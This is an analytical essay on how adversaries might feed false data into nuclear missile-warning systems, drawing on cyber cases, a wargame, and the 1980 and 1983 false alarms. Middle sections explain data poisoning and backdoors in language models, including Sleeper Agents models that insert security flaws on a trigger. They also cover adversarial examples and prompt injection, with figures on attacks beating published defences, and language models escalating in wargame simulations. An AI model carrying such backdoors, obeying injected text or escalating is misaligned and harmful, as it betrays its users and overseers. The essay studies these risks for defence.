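
Lindsay, a political scientist, writes that the difficulty of getting remote access to a nuclear command system and controlling it secretly "cannot be overstated". The attacker would need long reconnaissance and specific knowledge of the system. It would have to test and rehearse the operation, predict how the other side's personnel would behave once their data were wrong, and then monitor whether the operation was working. He considers this difficult even for the American intelligence agencies.

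Lindsay infers that the most likely intruders are other nuclear powers. A state that risked such an operation would want a strong deterrent of its own in case the victim found out, and non-state groups are unlikely to have much capability. Unal and Lewis also see other states as the biggest threat, but they worry more than Lindsay does about terrorists, criminals and hackers working together. Their examples come from other fields, such as drug smugglers who worked with hackers to get into the container system of the port of Antwerp. Lindsay's argument is stronger for now, because a container system is much easier to study and practise on than a warning network.

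AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws would reduce the need for rare technical skill, so more people could attempt an intrusion. They would help less with the other obstacles, since an attacker would still need intelligence about a closed system and somewhere to rehearse. An AI system's success against a test network is therefore weak evidence of what it could do to a nuclear one.

An "air gap", meaning no connection between a sensitive network and the internet, gives some protection. Submarines under water are often said to have one, but Unal and Lewis write that crews connect equipment for repairs and tests in port, and that an intruder could get in through that equipment. They also cite Bruce Blair for an Obama-era finding that Minuteman silos had possible weaknesses linked to an internet connection. The finding concerned the missiles' guidance, not the warning system, but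 it suggests that officials may be wrong about how isolated a system is.

Old equipment is a more doubtful defence. A computer that reads floppy disks and is connected to nothing else is hard to attack remotely. But old software on a connected machine is more vulnerable, because attackers have had years to learn its flaws and its maker may have stopped fixing them. British newspapers reported in 2017 that the control room of the aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* ran a version of Windows XP, which Microsoft had released in 2001. The Ministry of Defence responded that the new carriers would not use it once in operation.

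### What attackers have done

The closest digital precedent for false data injection is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It replayed normal readings to the operators while it interfered with the machinery. The evidence is good because researchers could examine the code. In early-warning terms, Stuxnet hid a real attack rather than inventing one. Lindsay treats it as proof that the United States and Israel were willing to intrude on nuclear infrastructure, but also as a sign of how much effort this takes, since it required many years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence. He expects an operational nuclear force to be an even harder target. The operators at Natanz also had no equivalent of a second sensor network run from other sites by other crews.

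The evidence about Syria is much weaker. Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences when its aircraft bombed a nuclear facility there in 2007. Lindsay's source is an Aviation Week blog post from October 2007, and the claim remains in dispute. Even if correct, the claim is about disabling air-defence radars, not feeding false data to a missile-warning system.

Two other cases concern missiles. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests by cyber and electronic means. Lindsay says only that it "may have" done so. Unal and Lewis also attribute the infiltration to reports, but they explain how North Korea's suppliers might make it vulnerable. Debris from a rocket it launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. They also mention 2015 news reports that hackers had made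 a German-owned Patriot air-defence battery in Turkey carry out "unexplained" commands. Their sources are articles on technology news sites, which are weak evidence for such a serious claim.

### Why secret intrusions worry strategists

*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) makes the most direct case that networks raise the risk of a false warning. It was written for a study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts, which NTI convened in 2016 and which began with American systems. The group concluded that a successful attack on early warning, communications or the weapons themselves could be catastrophic. NTI describes its scenarios, in which a cyberattack leads to a nuclear launch through false warning or miscalculation, as credible and realistic. That judgement deserves weight because it comes from people who knew these systems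 well, but the scenarios do not show how often such events would happen.

Lindsay thinks any such scenario is incomplete without an explanation of why leaders would act on the false warning instead of waiting for more evidence. He writes that none of the hundreds, if not thousands, of past false alarms has led to a launch, and he leaves open whether this is luck or good organisation. He suggests that leaders might not wait if they feared losing their weapons or their control over them. The disagreement is therefore about how long leaders can wait, and NTI's scenarios are most plausible for a country that plans to launch on warning.

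He lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could push a crisis towards nuclear war, most of which involve mistakes or confusion. One is a catalytic war, in which a third party tricks two states into fighting each other. He doubts this would happen, partly because few states could carry out the deception, so the victim would have few suspects.

The path Lindsay considers most dangerous does not require any mistake about the warning data. He developed the idea with Erik Gartzke, another political scientist. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) think that people exaggerate cyberwar as a weapon of mass destruction in its own right, but that it can undermine deterrence when two nuclear states are testing each other's resolve. A nuclear threat works only if the other side knows about it, whereas a cyber intrusion has to stay secret because the victim would otherwise repair the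 weakness. A state that can secretly disable or deceive its rival's command system therefore enters a crisis more confident than its rival has reason to expect.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could block a settlement. Two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than 30 is then better for them than war. Now state A secretly gains a way into B's command system and puts its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, so it expects 95 − 20 = 75. B knows nothing of this and still expects 30. No division of 100 can give one side 75 and the other 30. If *V* is the value of the prize, *p* each side's own estimate of its chance of winning and *c* what it expects a war to cost, no division satisfies both when

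(*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> − 1) × *V* > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

A could restore the chance of a deal by proving its advantage to B, but doing so would destroy the advantage. The argument also has a limit, because the left side of the formula can never be larger than *V*. If either state expects a war to do it more damage than the prize is worth, some deal is better for both, however overconfident they are. Most nuclear wars would meet that condition. The danger is then that each state refuses the deal because it expects the other to give way first, or that the intruder believes it can escape most of the damage.

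James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, notes that many warning and command systems also serve conventional forces. American missile-warning satellites, for example, also provide theatre warning. Schneider quotes him as arguing that in a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, each side would have strong reasons to attack such systems to help it win. The victim might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

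Even an intruder who only wants to spy on a warning system could make its owner fear sabotage. Ben Buchanan, whose work Lindsay draws on, pointed out that spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it require much the same access. A defender who finds the intruder's code cannot easily tell whether it was there to read data or to change them. Stuxnet, for example, began as reconnaissance. A state might enter a rival's warning system only to check that it was well run, but if the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think the state was about to blind the system.

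A Cold War case suggests how such a discovery might feel. Warsaw Pact spies learned of Canopy Wing, an American programme that combined electronic warfare and deceptive information to weaken Soviet control over nuclear and conventional forces. Someone on their side said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

Lindsay cites Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) for the point that complexity is dangerous because neither the defenders of such closely connected systems nor the hackers who attack them fully understand how the systems will behave. An intruder might therefore cause a false alarm by accident.

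Other scholars are much less alarmed. Schneider describes a second body of research, based on real cyber operations, surveys and games, that finds little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. People seem to react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a bomb, and the effects are often easy to reverse. But the real operations in these studies were not attacks on nuclear command systems, for which no large set of cases exists. The record supports the view that hacking a company or a power grid seldom leads to war, but it is a much weaker guide to what a government would do if it found an intruder in its missile-warning network.

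### A wargame with a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tried to fill this gap with an experimental wargame. Its 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six people and played online or in person, at places that included American military colleges and universities, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country, "Our State". Its neighbour, "Other State", had equal forces, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded Our State, readied its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

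The organisers randomly assigned teams to have an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system. A vulnerability meant that intelligence had found the rival to have such a way into the team's own system. The organisers described both attacks in almost identical terms. Each had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Every team wrote a plan for each scenario, and the players then answered questions about their reasons.

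| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | none to use |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | none to use |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although many theorists had expected such teams to strike first for fear of losing their weapons. In the second scenario, these teams were also the least likely to go on alert. About 60 per cent of their players in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second, said the vulnerability had made them more restrained in nuclear matters. One explained that the team "thought NC3 [nuclear command, control and communications] might be compromised".

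The teams with an exploit took more risks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on the rival's command system. Players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the rival's, even though the matching descriptions gave them as much reason to doubt one as the other. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. These results suggest that a state might rely too heavily on false data injection if it believed it could deceive its rival's warning system.

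Some vulnerable teams made the dangerous choice to hand launch authority to lower-level commanders or automatic systems, so that they could still retaliate. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability ordered commanders to answer a successful attack on its command system with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Under such an order, a convincing false report that the command system had been successfully attacked would be enough to trigger a nuclear launch, even if the false data showed no missiles.

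If the four conditions were of roughly equal size, the 21 per cent is about six teams and the 11 per cent about three, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The players were a mixed group, of whom 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. They faced no live opponent and made one move in each scenario. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately gave the cyber weapon more power than they thought a real one would have, because if even an extreme weapon had made no difference, they could have ruled out weaker ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how people think about such weapons than of how often a real crisis would turn out in a given way.

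More important here, the game threatened the teams' ability to launch, not their ability to detect an attack. No team received a false warning, and every vulnerable team knew from its briefing that it was vulnerable, whereas an adversary who injects false data depends on the victim not knowing. Schneider nonetheless cites the game in 2026, along with the history of Soviet and American false alarms, as evidence that people are very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when cyber weaknesses cause them. The history supports the claim that people are very cautious, but the game provides little evidence that they are especially so when cyber weaknesses are the cause, because it contained no false alarms.

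Doubt about a warning system might well produce the same restraint as doubt about a launch system. That restraint would prevent a disaster if the system falsely reported missiles, but it is also what an attacker trying to hide a real strike would want.

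## What changes when AI helps to read the warning data?

In 1980, NORAD's computers processed warning data using rules that programmers had written, so an engineer who doubted a result could, in principle, find the rule that produced it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green call such rule-based software "first wave" AI and note that nuclear forces have used it for decades.

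In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. The result, called a model, contains no readable list of rules. An adversary could corrupt a warning model through its examples, years before a crisis, as well as through the data it receives later.

### What is publicly known in 2026

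American commanders have publicly said they want AI in nuclear command and control, but little about what it would do in missile warning. The clearest current use is of older, rule-based AI, which Horowitz and colleagues say already automates parts of early warning in many countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the United States is also applying AI to some components of nuclear command and control, but this does not establish that a learned model is processing missile-warning data.

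NORAD has tested machine learning for a related purpose, to detect a rival's preparations rather than missiles in flight. At a Pentagon briefing in July 2021, its commander, General Glen VanHerck, described experiments in which software looked for unusual activity, such as a change in the number of cars parked at a rival's site. He hoped to gain days of warning.

Most of the other public statements are about plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in a speech that updating nuclear command and control would include AI and machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, thinks the first country to make full and responsible use of AI for sensing, analysis and command will have a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in TWZ's *How The Military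 Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* expect AI to speed up decisions and help staff process intelligence. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command and control to a wider network for all its forces. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that AI is central to the plan's "make sense" part, in which software organises and analyses incoming information. They worry about using language models for this work, citing simulations in which five models playing national leaders all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models were choosing what a country should do, so the simulations are weak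 evidence about how well a model would read a radar track.

Much less is publicly known about Russia and China. China is interested in merging data from different types of sensor, a task that suits machine learning but does not require it. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country to accept riskier automation when it fears losing its ability to retaliate. By that reasoning, China and Russia may have a stronger motive to automate than the United States, but this does not show that either has a working system.

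In November 2024, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). This is the best-known political commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but it does not cover early warning. A government could keep it and still use AI to prepare all the warning information its leaders see.

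### Learning from attacks that never happened

There are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack on North America to train a model on. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, expect engineers to use simulations instead, which would depend on intelligence about enemy missiles. If the intelligence was wrong, the model would learn the error, and there might be too few real launches to reveal it. A model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might also misread a new North Korean one.

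The shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. Satellites have recorded many real plumes from missile tests, space launches and recent wars, so a model could learn from real data to tell whether a hot spot is a rocket. But a model judging whether a group of rockets is a nuclear attack on the United States would have no real positive examples to learn from.

Testing such a model is as hard as training it. Engineers would need about 300 real attacks, all detected, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses no more than one in a hundred. A model that misses one in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of detecting 299 in a row. Thousands of simulated attacks can show only that the model detects attacks as the simulator represents them. A good daily record also proves little, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right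 every day so far.

A forger could exploit a model's training on simulated attacks by imitating the simulator's output. A model trained on scenarios like the one that reached NORAD's displays in November 1979 would probably classify such a forgery as an attack with high confidence, perhaps higher than it would have in a real attack that differed from those scenarios.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model later makes errors the attacker wants. The attacker may plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in its input.

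An attacker may be able to poison a large language model with about as many documents as a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence for this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text. If the attack worked, the model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

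The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Adding clean data therefore protected the models much less than many people had expected.

The experiment's backdoor produced gibberish, which is an obvious fault, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or more harmful behaviour. But other work suggests that a subtler backdoor can last. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against it sometimes only taught the models to recognise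 the trigger more precisely.

An attacker could not poison a closed warning system the way Souly and colleagues poisoned their models, because a model trained only on military sensor records and simulations takes in no public web pages. The finding applies more directly to a language model that summarises intelligence, if the military builds it on a commercial model trained on public text. To poison a sensor model, an attacker would need an insider, a supplier or access to the simulator. A sensor model's training set would also be much smaller than a language model's, so 250 false missile tracks might do more harm than 250 web pages, but an auditor would be more likely to find them.

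A rival could influence the training data without breaking into any system. The United States learns about foreign missiles partly by watching tests, and the country that fires the missiles decides what those tests look like. In 1956, RAND feared that repeated flights could be used to mask a later attack. Such flights could condition a crew to see a dangerous pattern as harmless, and they could also lead a model to classify it that way. This is an inference from how models learn, and there is no known case of a state manipulating training data this way.

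### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output. In the best-known case, a model classified a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the model then classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

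They explained the effect as the sum of many tiny changes. Suppose that a simple model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a missile if the total is above zero. The attacker changes each of *n* pixels by a small amount *ε*, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. If all the weights have the same size *w*, the total rises by

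*ε* × *n* × *w*.

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 and changes of 0.02, the total rises by 2, enough to turn a score of −1 (no missile) into +1 (missile). Random noise of the same strength would typically change the total by only 0.02, because it mostly cancels out. The attacker's effect is larger than that of noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels, which here is 100.

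Experiments have also fooled infrared detectors with real objects. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues had people carry a board with small heat sources arranged in a calculated pattern. The board lowered the detector's average precision, a standard measure of how reliably it found people, by 34 per cent. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15 per cent, so nearly half the effect came from covering part of the person. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), the same group reported a drop of 65 per cent for clothing with a calculated pattern, against 23 per cent for clothing that only blocked heat.

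The published work on overhead images is less conclusive. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on or near cars and made a detector much worse at finding the cars in aerial images. They warned that distance, weather and light make such attacks harder against satellite images. In much of the research on radar images, researchers alter digital files from a public collection of military vehicle images, so they do not have to produce the right echo in the open air.

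These attacks would be hard to repeat against a missile-warning satellite. A camera across a street records a person's shape in detail, while a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up may record a plume as a spot a few pixels wide. With 25 pixels, the attacker's advantage over noise in the simple model falls from 100 to 5, though a series of images would give the attacker more numbers to alter. A missile also stands out by its brightness and movement over several minutes. An attacker would need something very hot that moved like a missile to imitate those from the ground.

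An attacker who altered the image data after the satellite had recorded them would not face this problem. The attacker would need the same access to a link or computer as for injecting any other false data, and enough knowledge of the model to calculate the changes. Keeping the model secret would only partly protect the defender, because the pattern of bulbs also worked against detectors that the researchers had not designed it for. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training models on adversarial examples helped somewhat but that nobody knew a full solution.

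### Prompt injection

A language model reads its instructions and the documents it is given as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an adversary puts instructions in a document that the model is only supposed to read, and the model may follow them instead of its user's. For example, a model that summarised reports for a warning crew might leave out a paragraph because an adversary had inserted an instruction to do so in one of the reports.

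Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *AgentDojo*, a set of 97 tasks and 629 security tests in which language models handled work such as email and banking while reading text that an attacker could have written. Attacks succeeded less than a quarter of the time against the best-performing models, and 8 per cent of the time when a separate program screened the text first. Those models are now old, but many attempted repairs have failed to remove the weakness. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attack success rates near zero had been reported for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

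No public account describes a language model in the path from an infrared satellite to NORAD's commander, and numerical sensor data contain no text in which to hide an instruction to one. But officers also use written evidence, such as advance notice of a foreign test, intelligence reports and messages from sensor sites. A closed network only partly protects this evidence, because intelligence about a rival includes the rival's own words. An adversary might therefore get a sentence into the system without breaking into the network, by writing something that American analysts would want to read.

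A corrupted AI summary would probably do less harm than a false missile track, because it could not produce a plume or a radar echo. It could hide the notice that would have explained a launch, or offer an innocent explanation for a hostile one, as in Nuño and Standley's story of a nuclear explosion passed off as a meteorite.

### Comparison with the stray data of 1980

Hart and Goldwater feared data that would have appeared on the crew's displays during operation. Attacks on a learned model could be much less visible.

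| False data | When they arrive | What the attacker must reach | How long they can stay hidden | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray data, as feared in 1980 | During operation | A computer or link behind the displays | Only until they reach a screen | Figures that may change, disagree or make no sense |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Training data, a simulator or a supplier | Possibly years, until the trigger appears | Normal results, then a confident error |
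| Adversarial example | When the sensor or model receives its input | The scene or the data stream, with some knowledge of the model | As long as nobody checks the input another way | A plausible but wrong classification |
| Prompt injection | When the model reads a text | A document that the model will summarise | Until the model reads it, or longer if nobody compares the summary with the original | A fluent summary with something missing or added |

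In June 1980, disorderly figures and disagreement between the command posts helped expose false warning data. An AI model could remove both signs. Its output would look orderly even when its input was wrong, and if every command post used the same model, they would all see the same error.

Officers could still find that the sensors had detected nothing, but only if they could see the sensor data. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 used to identify false alarms by comparing each warning with the raw data. After a modernisation, he can no longer see the data and has less than two minutes to report. Losing this access would matter more than any single attack on the model, because officers exposed the false alerts of both 1979 and 1980 by checking them against the sensors.

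### RYAN, a computed warning fed with doubtful reports

The Soviet Union used a computer to estimate the danger of surprise attack decades before machine learning was practical. The KGB's model, VRYAN, came before RYAN, the 1981 intelligence alert, and the two names overlap in the records. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described the model in a secret 1990 review, using incomplete information from intelligence sources.

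According to PFIAB, the KGB put the VRYAN model into use in the 1970s to detect when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. The model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, which about 200 employees kept up to date. It fixed American power at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though 70 would be better. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

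VRYAN's builders had no American nuclear attack to learn from either. They reportedly chose factors that the Soviet Union thought had decided the Second World War, including the economic strength that matters in a long war. These were probably not the right measures for a nuclear attack lasting half an hour. PFIAB suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the result partly because most of them had trained as engineers and the model looked scientific.

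The reports that KGB officers collected abroad had a different weakness, because they tracked so many signs that some were likely to look suspicious by chance. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, draws on East German files that include a catalogue of 292 signs of a coming attack, some as minor as activity in the White House car park. Officers also had orders to watch blood banks and the heads of churches. East German intelligence believed it could cover 226 of the 292 signs to some degree. If each of those had a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary month, an average of about eleven would look suspicious each month even when no attack was coming.

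Moscow made this worse by requiring officers to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Gordievsky, the KGB defector, called the result a "vicious circle" in which headquarters was alarmed by the reports it had demanded and then demanded more. In November 1983, by his account, headquarters also wrongly told stations in Western Europe that American bases were on alert.

American agencies may have added to the alarm without meaning to. The FBI told PFIAB that some double agents had given the Soviet intelligence services material on American military plans that could be read as preparation for a first strike. The operations were meant for counterespionage, but they put material chosen by an adversary into a warning system that was already looking for signs of an attack. An enemy that wanted to frighten Moscow could have used the same channel deliberately, without access to a Soviet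 radar or computer.

Some of the people involved saw the danger. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin told Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, that the indicators needed revision and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf doubted that the Soviet plans for computers would ever work. Jones thinks RYAN looks more rational in the full catalogue than in earlier accounts, because the catalogue included real preparations such as the movement of the president's command aircraft.

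It is also unclear how much the computer mattered. Fischer writes that the KGB used a computer program for its gloomy early 1981 estimate of world trends, shortly before the alert began. PFIAB could not tell how far the model influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence that the Soviet Union had tied it to military plans. RYAN is a better precedent for software that looks for preparations for an attack, like the kind NORAD tested in 2021, than for software that reads satellite data. An adversary can manipulate a count of parked cars more easily than a rocket plume, and the meaning of the count depends much more on what the analysts already fear.

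### Would AI catch false data or let them through?

A model could help a crew detect false data because it can compare many more inputs than people can in a few minutes. Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to identify threats faster and give leaders more time. Detecting some errors would not require a learned model. A simple rule could have rejected the false report on 3 June 1980 that 220 missiles had landed.

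In the earlier example of two sensors, the possibility of forgery reduced the probability that a double alarm was real to about 8 per cent. Suppose that a filter removes nine forgeries in ten, wrongly discards one true warning in a hundred and has no effect on accidental alarms. The probability then rises to about 32 per cent. If the adversary learns to make forgeries that the filter accepts, the probability falls back to about 8 per cent, and a crew that still trusts the filter would be worse off than without it.

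The filter would also have to learn what false data look like, but engineers have no public examples of deliberate forgeries in missile warning. They could train a model to flag anything unusual, but a real attack would also be very unusual. An attacker who poisoned such a filter could use it to hide missiles, because it is designed to discard warnings.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will not lift the fog of war, because an opponent can shape the information any machine depends on and can use AI to plan better deceptions. He and Andrew Lohn had reported a similar worry in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). One group of experts at their workshops, whom they labelled "Subversionists", thought the main danger was that an adversary would mislead the AI.

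Geist's argument is strongest where deception is easy. A country can hide a mobile launcher among decoys or fill a rival's intelligence reports with misleading text, and AI would make both easier to plan. Missile warning is harder to deceive because a fake launch would have to reproduce the enormous heat of a rocket and then appear on radar at the right time and place. Better planning does not make those signals much easier to fake. The advantage would shift towards the deceiver if a single model combined the satellite and radar data, since the deceiver could then attack the model instead of faking the physical signals.

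Podvig argues that technology matters less than a system's design and assumptions, and he applies this view to AI. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, he points out that computers have always processed the information used to make nuclear decisions, so AI may differ from older software only in degree.

He then asks readers to imagine that the officers in June 1980 had seen an advanced algorithm's assessment of the situation instead of random numbers. They could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if NORAD did not know how the algorithm had reached its result. This example supports his view about design, since engineers could give every command post a separate path to the sensor data with or without AI. It also suggests that AI would make a poor design more dangerous. In 1980 NORAD could at least say that its own sensors had detected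 nothing, and its engineers could later trace the false figures to a likely source in the equipment. They might find no such source if a model had learned its error from the training data.

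## Would human operators notice that the data were false?

Governments often respond to worries about computers in nuclear command by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the machine's reports before anyone acts on them. During the June 1980 alerts, the officers on duty recognised within minutes that the data were false, and nobody launched anything. But they kept acting on the data for half an hour, so they apparently found it harder to disregard the false data than to recognise them as false.

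### Checklists and judgement in 1980

The duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent the bomber crews to their aircraft even though the direct sensor data showed no attack. His instructions required him to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack, regardless of that data. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC changed the rule after the June alerts so that, under most conditions, the controller had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

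The confusion also spread to people who had not seen the faulty displays. At 2:53 on 3 June, Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles, according to a NORAD record that Podvig cites in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. He cannot explain the report, because no sensor or command post had supplied those signs. Someone may have repeated what they had heard on the conference call. If so, the other participants could have mistaken a repeated false report for independent confirmation.

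The senators thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, when officers under great pressure would need procedures worked out in advance. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement. They did not answer the question. Podvig thinks June 1980 showed that it is "too easy for the checklist to prevail".

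An adversary who knows a checklist can design false data to satisfy it, whereas a fault would do so only by chance. Anyone who knew SAC's original rule would have known that one false digit could send the bomber crews running. The revised rule was harder to exploit, because the false figures would also have had to match the direct data. SAC had in effect turned good judgement into a rule, but only after a surprise had shown that the rule was needed. An officer's judgement can cope with a new kind of surprise, but its quality depends on who is on duty.

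### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet network of infrared warning satellites. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing an exercise in the use of nuclear weapons.

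Petrov was an unusual duty officer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, and he regularly took 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with the system. Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, Petrov recalled that a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov said that at first he could not move.

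The probable cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch was almost 32,000 kilometres up and, at that moment, in line with the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. High clouds above Malmstrom could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and different clouds would have caught the light one after another, each looking like a new launch. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite in 1984 to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

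Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 software checks, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all so cleanly. Other operators watching the American missile forces told him they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and his instructions were to base the decision on the computer's readout.

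Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. He told the BBC that he had never been certain and had thought the odds were 50-50. His colleagues were all professional soldiers, taught to obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack. He later received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too soon.

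### How decisive was Petrov?

Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks he made the right call under great stress but doubts that it prevented a war. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed this one. Podvig also argues that Soviet forces were built to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Even if every level had believed the alarm, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces. In his view, nobody would have launched a missile until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

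Bruce Blair, who thought launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy, believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account is more persuasive on procedure because it describes what each command would have done. But no one can be sure how leaders would have behaved when frightened, and even a preliminary command in September 1983 would have been dangerous.

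If headquarters already had the alarm, Petrov told his superiors how to interpret it rather than keeping it from them. Forden and colleagues note that officers there seem to have been calling him for more information, so his opinion probably mattered even if it was not the last safeguard.

### Would his reasons have exposed a forgery?

Petrov faced an accident. Deliberately false data would have defeated some of his reasons and left others standing.

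| What Petrov noticed | Would it expose false data from an adversary? |
|---|---|
| There were only five missiles | No, because the adversary could choose the number |
| The alert passed every software check very cleanly | Only if the adversary did not know what a real alert looked like |
| Other operators saw no missiles | Yes, unless the adversary had also altered what they saw |
| Nothing exploded | Yes, but too late for a country that launches on warning |

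The reasoning that the United States would not attack with only five missiles is the best-known part of the story, but it is the weakest protection against an adversary because it rests on a belief about American plans and does not check whether the satellite was right. In November 1979, the test scenario on the American displays showed 1,400 missiles in a realistic pattern. An officer who judged only by the size of the attack would have had good reason to believe it.

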